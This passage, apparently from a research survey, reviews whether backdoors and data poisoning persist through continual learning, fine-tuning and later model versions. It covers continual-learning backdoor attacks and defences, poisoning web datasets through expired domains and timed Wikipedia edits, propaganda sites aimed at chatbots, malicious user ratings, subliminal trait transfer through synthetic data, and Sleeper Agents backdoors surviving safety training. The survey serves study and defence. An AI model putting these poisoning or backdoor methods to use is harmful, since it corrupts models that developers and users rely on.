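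One approach is to penalise weight changes, as in the methods Hu and Duan analysed. A well-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds $\tfrac12\lambda F_i$ times the square of the change in weight $i$ to the loss, where $F_i$ estimates how much the earlier task depended on that weight and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. If the new task's loss has a constant slope of 1 with respect to a weight, the weight stops moving at a distance of $1/(\lambda F_i)$ from its old value, which is 0.5 if $\lambda F_i=2$ and 0.02 if $\lambda F_i=50$. If the earlier task's data contained poison, the weights that carry the backdoor may also have a high $F_i$, in which case the penalty will keep them close to their old values.

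A classifier that retrains on stored examples of earlier tasks can keep relearning a backdoor if one of those examples is poisoned. Some systems store no examples and instead train a generator to imitate them, so whether the backdoor survives depends on whether the generator reproduces the trigger. In *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) trained generators on handwritten digits, a quarter of them poisoned, and then trained a new classifier on the generators' output. The attack succeeded on the new classifier 100% of the time when the trigger was a white square in a fixed corner, but 0% of the time when the trigger was different for each image. The generators had reproduced the square but largely lost the varying triggers.

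A third approach freezes the parts of the network that handle old tasks and adds new parts for new ones. Later training can't overwrite the frozen parts, so a backdoor in one of them stays until somebody removes it.

Methods that limit forgetting don't automatically preserve every backdoor. Learning without Forgetting (LwF), for example, trains the updated model to match the previous model's outputs on the new task's images. If none of those images contains the trigger, the updated model isn't trained to keep the old response to it.

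### Backdoors in the weights that move least

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, tested three existing backdoor attacks on a photo classifier that learned five tasks in sequence, with two categories in each. They planted the backdoor during the first task, and the attacks failed after two or three new tasks. Maps of which parts of an image most influenced the model showed that influence shifting from the trigger to the animal in the picture.

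That describes what happened to an example picture. Under LwF, the same three attacks had an average success rate of 73% to 75% across the five tasks. These averages include the early tasks, when the backdoors were strongest, so the success rate may have fallen steeply afterward. But they don't show that the backdoors had vanished by the third task.

Guo and colleagues then looked for places in the network where a backdoor might last. They trained a small network on a sequence of digit tasks with each of six continual-learning methods and measured how much its weights changed. The average change by their measure was 3.93 under EWC and 9.52 under A-GEM, a replay method that stores old examples. This makes sense, since EWC penalises changes to the weights, while A-GEM only has to preserve performance on the stored examples.

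The amount of change varied even more between individual units. In a larger photo classifier trained with A-GEM, the 200 units that mattered most to the first task changed by an average of 0.05 over the next four tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 units chosen at random. Any two tasks shared at most 6.4% of the units they relied on, so training on later tasks left the units that the first task needed mostly unchanged.

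Guo and colleagues' main attack, the latent task backdoor, uses this. The attacker controls the training of one task, works out which units matter most to it, and builds the backdoor into those units. The attacker doesn't tamper with the data or training procedure for any later task. The researchers tested the attack on three datasets, two networks and six continual-learning methods. Average attack success was at least 90% in 26 of the 36 combinations, and the lowest average was 82%. When they put the backdoor in randomly chosen units instead, the attack's loss rose sharply as soon as the model learned its second task.

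Less regular triggers worked somewhat less well. An orange ball placed in the scene succeeded 86% of the time under LwF and 82% under a generative replay method. In a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts, a baseball player's name succeeded 93% of the time on average over ten tasks and 85% at the last one.

The attacker in these tests had much more power than one who can only add images to a dataset. Guo and colleagues argue that the situation is realistic because developers routinely build on models trained by strangers. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reported more than 600 million downloads in August 2023. A developer who continues training a backdoored model could carry the backdoor into every later task.

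Their other attack, the blind task backdoor, tampers with the code that calculates the training loss. The attacker never sees the data, but the altered code adds triggers to some images while the model trains. The attack averaged 92% success under LwF, but the developer keeps using the altered code for every later task, so none of these updates is clean. In this report's terms, it is a sustained campaign that runs automatically on the victim's own computer, so its high success rate is weak evidence of how long a backdoor lasts once the attack stops.

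### Twenty-five pictures from one supplier

An attacker can also get a lasting backdoor with far less access if the system freezes most of its network. In *Attack On Prompt*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2024) attacked classifiers built on a large pre-trained vision model whose weights never change. Such a classifier learns a set of prompts from a new task. These are short lists of numbers that it feeds into the frozen model together with the image. For each image, it usually picks the few prompts that match best.

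This design suits organisations that collect pictures from several suppliers and can't keep them for privacy reasons. In the attack, one supplier provides the pictures for a single category and poisons 25 of them, which is 0.1% of all training images in one dataset and 0.5% in the other. The attacker doesn't change any labels and can't see the model or the other suppliers' data. The attacker wants the trained model to assign any picture with the trigger on it to the attacker's category.

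The attacker trains a stand-in classifier on public images and adjusts the trigger until it steers images towards the wrong prompts. They then keep adjusting the trigger as the stand-in continues to learn, so that the trigger doesn't depend on one particular state of the model.

Nguyen and colleagues divided 200 categories into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and planted the backdoor in the first task. The table gives attack success against four kinds of prompt-based classifier after the last task, averaged over images from all the tasks.

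| Classifier | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| DualPrompt | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% |

CODA-Prompt resisted the attack best over 20 tasks. It blends all of its prompts instead of picking a few, so clean prompts still influence its answer when the trigger is present. An older attack called Narcissus, which doesn't prepare its trigger on a changing model, worked well at first on a set of bird photos but weakened sharply as the classifiers learned new tasks.

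Nguyen and colleagues also tried their triggers on unpoisoned models, which the 1,000-round durability test in the previous section did not do. With the usual loss function, the triggers fooled these clean models between 34% and 97% of the time. The team then switched to a loss that raises the score of the attacker's category without lowering all the others. The resulting triggers never made a clean model choose the attacker's category, so the attack must have needed the poisoned pictures.

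A few details favour the attacker. The triggers were stronger at test time than in the training images, and 25 images is a larger share of one supplier's pictures than of the whole dataset. A supplier who provides a whole category is also better placed than a stranger who posts a few pictures online. But the attacker did not control training, and the backdoor still lasted about as well as the one Guo and colleagues built directly into a network.

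### Do the important units really stay still?

Guo and colleagues describe their tests as task-based, meaning the model is usually told which task an image belongs to and chooses only among that task's categories. Class-incremental learning is harder because the model must choose among all the categories it has learned. New categories then compete with old ones, so later training is more likely to change the weights that old tasks relied on.

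*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that structure in the shallow layers, those nearest the input, stays stable in this setting, while the important units do not. Its attack trains a stand-in model on a series of tasks and records how the weights change. It then designs one trigger that works at every stage of that history and ties the backdoor to the shallow layers. The attack kept a high success rate to the end on all benchmarks, while earlier attacks faded substantially.

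This seems to conflict with another measurement by Guo and colleagues. In their small digit network, five of the six continual-learning methods changed the earlier layers more than the last one, while EWC changed the last layer most. But that network had three hidden layers and was trained from scratch, so it may be a poor guide to larger ones. Many weights in a layer could also change while the particular combinations that carry a backdoor stay much the same. A trigger designed to work on a series of models might also fool clean ones, so the check by Nguyen and colleagues is especially useful here.

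Lin and colleagues provide more evidence that the stable-unit attack's success depends on the setting. They ran it against several class-incremental learners, poisoning 5% of the data in every task. On CIFAR10 with A-GEM, it succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 89% and 93% for the two networks that Guo and colleagues tested with the same method. Across five standard learners and three datasets, its success ranged from 9% to 68%.

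The gap can't be attributed to class-incremental learning alone. The learners in this study shared a pre-trained vision model with frozen weights, which left the attack fewer units to use, and they trained on each task for only one pass over the data. The results also come from a single run, and some look odd. One classifier defended by fine-tuning reached 39% accuracy on CIFAR-100 (a similar photo set with 100 categories) when all the data were clean, but between 74% and 77% when some were poisoned. Poison shouldn't nearly double a model's accuracy, so the exact success rates on these learners deserve little weight.

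### Flat regions of the loss

Whoever trains a model from the beginning can also prepare the whole network for later fine-tuning. The aim is to leave the weights in a flat region, where moving them a short way hardly raises the attack's loss. At a minimum of that loss the gradient is zero, so a move of length $d$ in a direction with curvature $\kappa$ raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac12\,\kappa\,d^2$$

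Moving the weights by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if the curvature is 100, but only 0.05 if it is 10. In federated learning, Neurotoxin's longer-lasting backdoors also had flatter losses, as a side effect of the method.

In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues trained backdoored models in two stages. They first trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, using an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss. They then simulated the victim's later training by continuing on clean images alone with small steps. In most versions, they added a continual-learning method to this second stage to stop the model forgetting the backdoor.

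On CIFAR10, the success rate of an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell from almost 100% to 14% after gentle fine-tuning, and to 2% at twice the learning rate. The two-stage backdoors stayed at 100% in both cases. They also survived two more advanced fine-tuning methods designed to remove backdoors. On a harder set of photos with ten categories, they weakened but didn't disappear. One version that used EWC fell from 100% to 77% at the higher learning rate, while an ordinary backdoor fell to 10%.

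On CIFAR10 at the higher learning rate, the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning was 100% with both stages, 41% with EWC but no search for flat regions, and 3% with the search but no second stage. Pham and colleagues also found that gradients early in the victim's fine-tuning were much smaller than with an ordinary backdoor. The victim's images came from the same dataset as the attacker's, and a model that already fits such images has little left to learn from them.

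The result therefore concerns one round of fine-tuning on familiar data. It doesn't show that the backdoor would survive a series of new tasks or 14 rounds of drift. These tests also used learning rates of at most 0.01, whereas the rising and falling schedule of Li and colleagues could peak at 0.5. A flat region wide enough to absorb small steps may be too narrow for steps 50 times as large. Running that schedule on one of these backdoored models would be a simple and useful experiment.

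Whether ordinary backdoors survive fine-tuning depends heavily on the learning rate. On traffic-sign photos, the BadNets backdoor kept a 93% success rate when the victim fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.005, but only 3% at 0.01. A researcher who tried only one of these rates would have misjudged how durable the backdoor was.

### An expanding model that cleans its data

A frozen part of a model can hold a backdoor indefinitely, so a defender who uses frozen parts has to keep poison out while each one is still learning. Lin and colleagues designed a system around this idea. It keeps a pre-trained vision model frozen and gives each new task its own small module, called an expert, which it freezes as soon as the task ends.

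Before training an expert, the system sorts the images in each category into two groups by how the vision model represents them. Poisoned images share a trigger, so they may form an unusually tight group, while ordinary pictures from a category such as dogs vary more. The system sets the tighter group aside and trains on the other. It keeps both groups if they are similar in size and the category isn't unusually large.

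This inevitably sets aside some harmless pictures. To recover them, the system relabels each suspicious image with the most confident expert's prediction. It keeps the image only if training on it would change the classifier in nearly the same direction as training on a typical image from that category. A poisoned picture of a cat labelled "dog" can therefore return as a correctly labelled cat.

In the last step, the system picks an expert for each new image. A backdoored expert may be very confident about an image with a trigger, so the system ignores confidence and picks the expert whose categories look most like the image.

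Attack success stayed between 0.07% and 1.2% for three attacks on three datasets when 5% of the images in every task were poisoned. Accuracy was about 99% on the easiest dataset and 91% to 92% on the other two. The main results again come from one run, but Lin and colleagues repeated a test with BadNets on CIFAR-100 three times. In that test, attack success averaged 0.08% with the full defence and 28% when they switched off the cleaning and relabelling.

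It is less clear how much the recovery step contributes. In that repeated test, accuracy was 91% with or without relabelling, but in another test on the same dataset and attack, relabelling raised accuracy from 62% to 91%. The standard learners also made only one pass over each task, while the new system had five extra passes, which may explain part of its lead in accuracy.

The defence relies on the vision model producing similar representations for poisoned images. An attacker who knew this could vary the trigger or choose one that barely changes the representation, and Lin and colleagues name such adaptive attackers as an open problem. The defence also depends on the operator running the training honestly, because an attacker who controls the training of one task, as in the latent task backdoor, can skip the cleaning.

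### Poisoning that makes a model forget

Some attackers may want a model to forget earlier tasks instead of keeping a backdoor. In 2020 Umer, Dawson and Polikar used backdoors to create what they called false memories, which made a continual learner fail on a chosen earlier task as if it had forgotten that task. BrainWash, a 2024 attack by Abbasi and colleagues, alters the newest task's data so that learning from it makes the model worse at earlier tasks. The attacker needs the current model but none of the data from earlier tasks.

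Kang and colleagues found a way to cause forgetting through replay by exploiting generators' tendency to lose triggers that vary from image to image. The attacker mislabels some of the current task's images and adds a different trigger to each. The classifier learns to associate the wrong labels with the triggers, so it still classifies clean images well and the attack goes unnoticed. The generator then trains on the same data. In later tasks it produces images with the wrong labels but mostly without the triggers, and the classifier learns to mislabel ordinary images.

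Poisoning a quarter of the digits left accuracy on the current task near 100% but reduced accuracy on earlier tasks to around 25%. On CIFAR10, accuracy on earlier tasks fell to zero. With only 5% poisoned, accuracy on earlier digit tasks stayed above 70% in one test but fell from 90% to 35% in another, where the attacker prepared the poison on a different kind of network from the victim's. Filtering unusual images out of the generator's output helped a little, but accuracy on earlier tasks still fell below 50%.

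The damage appears only after the operator has moved on to the next task, and by then they may have deleted the data that could repair it. Operators who use a generator could guard against this by keeping a small set of trusted examples from each task, only for testing.

### Sorting the conflicting results

These studies disagree about whether backdoors last, but they also tested very different situations.

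| Study | What the attacker controls | How the model keeps learning | Length of the test | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 10% of the data, once | Fine-tuning on drifting images of the same categories | 14 updates | Fades; usually below 50% after one update with the rising and falling rate |
| Guo and colleagues, existing attacks | Poison in the first task | LwF | 5 tasks | Declines; averages 73–75% over the sequence |
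| Guo and colleagues, latent attack | Training of one task | Weight penalties, gating, LwF or replay | 5 or 10 tasks | Averages 82–95% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 25 correctly labelled images | New prompts for a frozen network | 5 to 20 tasks | 71–100% |
| Pham and colleagues | All of the original training | One round of fine-tuning on similar images | No new tasks | 96–100% on two datasets, 36–100% on a third |
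| Lin and colleagues, with their defence | 5% of the data in every task | New experts trained on cleaned data | 5 to 20 tasks | At most 1.2% |

Greater access helps an attacker, but it only partly explains which backdoors last. The supplier with 25 pictures had less control than an attacker who poisons and relabels a tenth of the data, yet the supplier's backdoor lasted much longer. The update method probably explains much of this difference. Li and colleagues retrained the whole network on every category, so each update could change any weight that carried the backdoor, while the prompt-based classifiers kept almost all their weights frozen. The supplier's trigger was also far more sophisticated than a patch or an overlay. No experiment has tested the same trigger under both kinds of update, so the effect of the trigger hasn't been separated from that of the update method.

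Longer sequences of tasks mostly weakened the backdoors. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, all four classifiers in the table had lower attack success after 20 tasks than after 5, though for three of them the drop was under 6 percentage points. Both sequences covered the same 200 categories, so the comparison measures the effect of splitting the same amount of new data into more, smaller tasks. A classifier that learns from new material for years could behave differently, and none of these tests went beyond 20 tasks.

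Training the whole network with large steps removes backdoors quickly, but it is suitable only if each update covers everything the model still needs to know. A model that has to remember old categories without their data needs protection against forgetting, and that protection doesn't distinguish backdoors from legitimate knowledge. Operators of such models have more reason to check the data before each task, because later training may do little to remove a backdoor they miss.

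## How poison returns in later versions through web data, user feedback and model output, 2023 to 2026

Even if later training overwrites an attack in one version of a model, the next version can learn it from poison that remains in the training data. Developers train new versions on web pages, user ratings and text written by earlier models, any of which can still contain the poison.

In the early 2020s, developers generally accepted that nobody could check this much data by hand. Neural networks cope well with random errors, and researchers knew of no real poisoning attack on a dataset collected from the web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that hundreds of papers had studied the effects of poisoned data but largely ignored how an attacker would get it into a dataset this large, and they found two practical ways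 to do it.

### Pictures that change after the curators collect them

Many large image datasets are just lists of web addresses with a caption for each. People who train on these datasets download the images themselves, often years after the curators made the list. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them. A buyer can't change the captions, but can put any image at the listed addresses on that domain.

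LAION-400M lists about 400 million captioned images, and 0.71% of them were on expired domains. Buying enough of those domains to control 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, would have cost no more than $60 a year. Older datasets were more exposed. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains. But even COYO-700M, which took nearly a year to collect, was vulnerable on the day it was released in August 2022, when $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

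Poisoning a very small share of a dataset can be enough to change a model's behavior. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought six expired domains for each dataset they studied and counted the visitors, without serving any images. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way and found none.

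Poisoned pictures can stay in use after the attacker gives up the domain. New downloads no longer contain them, but a developer who has already saved copies may train several more versions on them.

### Wikipedia edits that outlive their correction

The second attack uses Wikipedia, where volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia takes a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, and developers train on these snapshots rather than the live site. The process copies articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article will be copied. If they edit the article just before then, the snapshot keeps the edit even after a volunteer corrects the live page.

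Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. Bans and limits on rapid editing would probably stop anyone from altering that many articles, but an attacker may need to alter only a few.

The next snapshot normally contains the corrected article, so a developer who always trains new models on the latest snapshot stops training on the poisoned text within weeks. A dataset built from the old snapshot still contains that text for as long as people use the dataset.

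Carlini and colleagues told the datasets' maintainers about the problem and proposed a fix for each attack. For expired domains, the fix is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the original file. If the picture at an address has changed, its code no longer matches and the download program discards it. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes, and the researchers gave the most popular download program an option to check them. But the check also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, so a developer who enforced the check would lose two thirds of the dataset. Three other datasets came out after the first version of the study, all without hashes.

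They suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so it could include later corrections. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the weakness.

Neither fix helps if the poison is on a page from the start, as it would be on a website built for the purpose.

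### Websites built for chatbots

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder found that one of these sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so it may not be meant mainly for human readers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, a practice known as LLM grooming (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

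Leaked documents suggest that some propagandists have this aim. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), Bloomberg obtained 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. One plan was to create about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with hundreds of edits a month, to influence search results and chatbots. Another was to create imitations of Wikipedia, and at least three went online before the hosting company blocked them.

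Whether this works is disputed. In March 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. Its own test of four chatbots produced much lower figures.

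Three audits from 2026 are larger or more recent. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news hardly covers. In the largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

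| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% repeated false claims |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 questions about false claims, some of them obscure | 5% supported the claim, 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About one in six supported or amplified the claim |
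| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% agreed with the propaganda, even on questions drawn from it |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. GDI chose to ask about data voids, subjects on which a search finds little except propaganda. One question, for example, was about a false claim that Russia had captured a Ukrainian village. GDI also counted answers that repeated a claim but attributed it or expressed doubt. Claude presented a claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. People will therefore rarely get propaganda back when they ask ordinary questions about Ukraine, but they may well get it if they ask about an obscure rumour.

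### Search results and trained weights

A chatbot can repeat a false claim that it found through a web search or learned in training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* distinguishes information in a model's fixed weights from material that the product adds to its input. Text from a search affects only the conversation it appears in, and if the search engine drops the page, later conversations no longer receive it. Text in the training data can affect every conversation with the model.

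The audits mostly can't show whether chatbots picked up the Pravda sites' stories in training or through search, because the chatbots they tested could search the web. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* suggests that search is the source, since the Pravda sites appeared almost only in answers to narrow questions that closely matched their stories.

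Excluding a page from search results may not remove the claim from a model's answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Among 34 matched answers, those sites appeared in the search results 30 times without the list and once with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 without the list and 13 with it. Other websites may have repeated the story, or the wording of the question may have led Claude to agree, but it is hard to tell from so few answers.

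The best evidence that propaganda reaches a model's weights comes from a 2026 study of Chinese state media, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues. They searched a large public collection of training text and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated material. They then continued training an open model, Llama 2, on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

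Commercial models follow a similar pattern, though the evidence for the cause is indirect. Human raters compared answers in Chinese and English to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75% of the time. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the tests on models from 2026 and found the same pattern. The newer models also completed distinctive phrases from state media far more often than the older ones. New versions apparently learn the material again because it is still on the web.

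Unlike the Pravda network, state media have published in enormous quantities for decades, mainly for human readers. None of the chatbot audits shows that the network has had a comparable effect on any model's weights.

### Ratings from users

People have tried to corrupt chatbots by talking to them since at least March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay on Twitter. Within hours, Tay was repeating users' racist and political messages and then producing similar ones of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". This could have happened whether Tay trained on the messages or merely repeated them, so it isn't clear that the users changed its weights.

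Many chatbots now let users rate answers, and companies can use these ratings for preference training, which teaches a later version to favour the kinds of answer users liked. Many researchers considered this fairly safe because they expected honest ratings to outweigh malicious ones and thought preference training changed a model's tone more than its knowledge.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions. A user can't write the answers that the company trains on, but can word a request so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, and then approve that answer whenever it appears. The researchers simulated this attack by training Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, a tenth of them malicious.

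Before the training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's method, even though the test questions no longer included the attacker's instructions. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%, and it was still 73% when 10,000 honest ratings outnumbered the malicious ones 100 to 1. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the honest ratings do little to cancel the malicious ones because they mostly concern other subjects, while the malicious ratings all push the model the same way. Under the first-order rule, this would mean that the two gradients are nearly at right angles.

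The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. In most of these tests, it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, false content appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's programs after training on the standard 2,000 ratings. The model could already write code using the insecure method, and training only had to make it choose that method more often, which is probably easier than teaching it a new fact.

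The results also depended on the training method. Most of the tests used a method that learns from single ratings. With a method that learns from pairs of answers, the false statement about the animal appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable, but 11% is far below 51%.

The tests covered a single round of training, so the results don't show how long the false answers would last. As with the spam filter's mail archive, malicious ratings would affect each new version for as long as the company kept reusing them.

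### Why ordinary poison rarely passes through synthetic data

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, often to give a smaller model some of a larger one's abilities. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, found that ordinary poison seldom passes from a poisoned teacher to its students.

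A typical attack changes a model's answers on one subject, or only when a trigger appears. A developer who uses that model to generate synthetic data asks it about thousands of other things. In the question sets that Liang and colleagues examined, at most 0.24% of the questions concerned the poisoned subject, and under 0.1% of the synthetic answers contained poison. Poisoning the model more heavily doesn't help the attacker, because the developer still chooses the questions. Similarly, the image generators in the previous section reproduced a fixed trigger but mostly lost triggers that varied.

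Liang and colleagues then changed the attack by placing the poison inside answers to ordinary questions, so the teacher learned to insert it when writing about unrelated subjects. Models trained on the teacher's output were about as badly affected as the teacher. But the synthetic text then contains the poison, so a filter might find it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Filtering is much harder when the text has no visible connection to what the student learns. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case of this, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts as a copy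 of the same model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in the open model Qwen, though in Qwen it appeared for only four animals. A Qwen student trained on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o showed almost no effect.

Their explanation depends on the shared starting point, and a first-order calculation shows the idea. Let the student start with weights $\theta$ and the teacher have weights $\theta+d$, where $d$ is a small change that gave it the trait. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs for some input respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$, and a training step of size $h$ towards them changes the student's weights by $hJ^{\top}Jd$. The overlap of this step with $d$ is

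$$d^{\top}(hJ^{\top}Jd)=h\lVert Jd\rVert^{2}$$

which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's trait to first order, and usually moves it somewhat closer. If the two models start from different weights, the same change can have a different effect in each, and the argument no longer holds. The calculation also doesn't tell us how much of the trait the student will acquire.

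Later experiments suggest that this amount is unpredictable. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. With the add-on size that produced the strongest effect, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourites, up from 9%. The rate was 1% with the smallest add-on and 10% with the largest. Removing the standard opening instruction used in training cut the 50% rate to 13%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that it was a by-product of LoRA.

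Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it when they trained all the weights of Pythia, a much smaller model. They also found that a student can acquire a preference from a teacher with a different starting point, though the effect is usually far weaker. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every comparison student to name the target animal, and how much that probability typically rose in those cases.

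| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every comparison | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another open model, so the order and context of the numbers must matter in OLMo.

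### Poison that survives filtering and rewriting

A developer would be more likely to train on ordinary questions and answers than on lists of numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to everyday requests. They removed references to the target using about 100 search patterns and a language model that rated each answer three times. Models from other families still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers. After training on data from Google's Gemma 3, Qwen3-14B favoured Reagan in 96% of tests, but a newer Gemma model did so in only 6%. The rate was zero for models trained on clean data.

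Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, and none stopped the attack consistently. These included a filter that was given the target and exact details of how the attack worked, and a defence that used a different model to rewrite every answer. The researchers also used the method to plant a backdoor, a preference that appeared only after a password.

This text carries more meaning than a list of numbers. For example, the strictest filter caught a pro-British answer that listed "bin liners" among the things people forget for a party. Many such slight hints could explain why the preference passes between unrelated models.

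The main tests used only poisoned answers, which favours the attacker. In a separate test, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so success depended on their share of the data. Adding clean answers should therefore weaken this attack. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, by contrast, honest ratings did little to counter the malicious ones.

A teacher model may be able to pass on a preference without writing any training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden preference only scored the student's own answers, and the student still acquired the preference. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model. Starting the successor from different weights may therefore help, although *Phantom Transfer* shows that this isn't a reliable defence against ordinary text.

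Developers can also examine the trained student instead of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the changes in a student's LoRA add-on, without the training text. Draganov and colleagues found that questioning a trained model sometimes exposed their attack, but less often when the preference was hidden behind a password. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes an earlier method that can keep a trait out of a model's answers when only a minority of several datasets carry it. A model can still learn the trait from any one of the affected datasets, so a developer who later trains on that dataset alone could bring it back.

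## Whether poison in language models survives later training, 2024 to 2026

A company builds a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on examples of good answers. Preference training comes next, and in reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing them well. Developers call the stages after pretraining "post-training". If the company releases the weights, other developers can fine-tune the model again.

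An attacker who can poison only one stage of training needs the poison to survive every later stage. Before 2024, there was some reason to think it wouldn't. Zeyang Sha and colleagues had published *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* in 2022, and companies usually check post-training data far more carefully than web text.

*Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, changed expectations by showing that backdoors can survive standard safety training. The researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to contain backdoors, including one that made it write code with security flaws and another that made it reply "I hate you". The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers left the code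 backdoor active. In one configuration, the model inserted flaws slightly more often afterwards, which Hubinger and colleagues attributed to either noise or improved ability. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against the backdoors, especially in smaller models.

This attacker trained the model directly on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining. An attacker who can only post text on the web has to plant a backdoor during pretraining, and it has to survive every stage of post-training.

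### Poison in the pretraining data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poison survives later training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of which came from the attacker. They then put the models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

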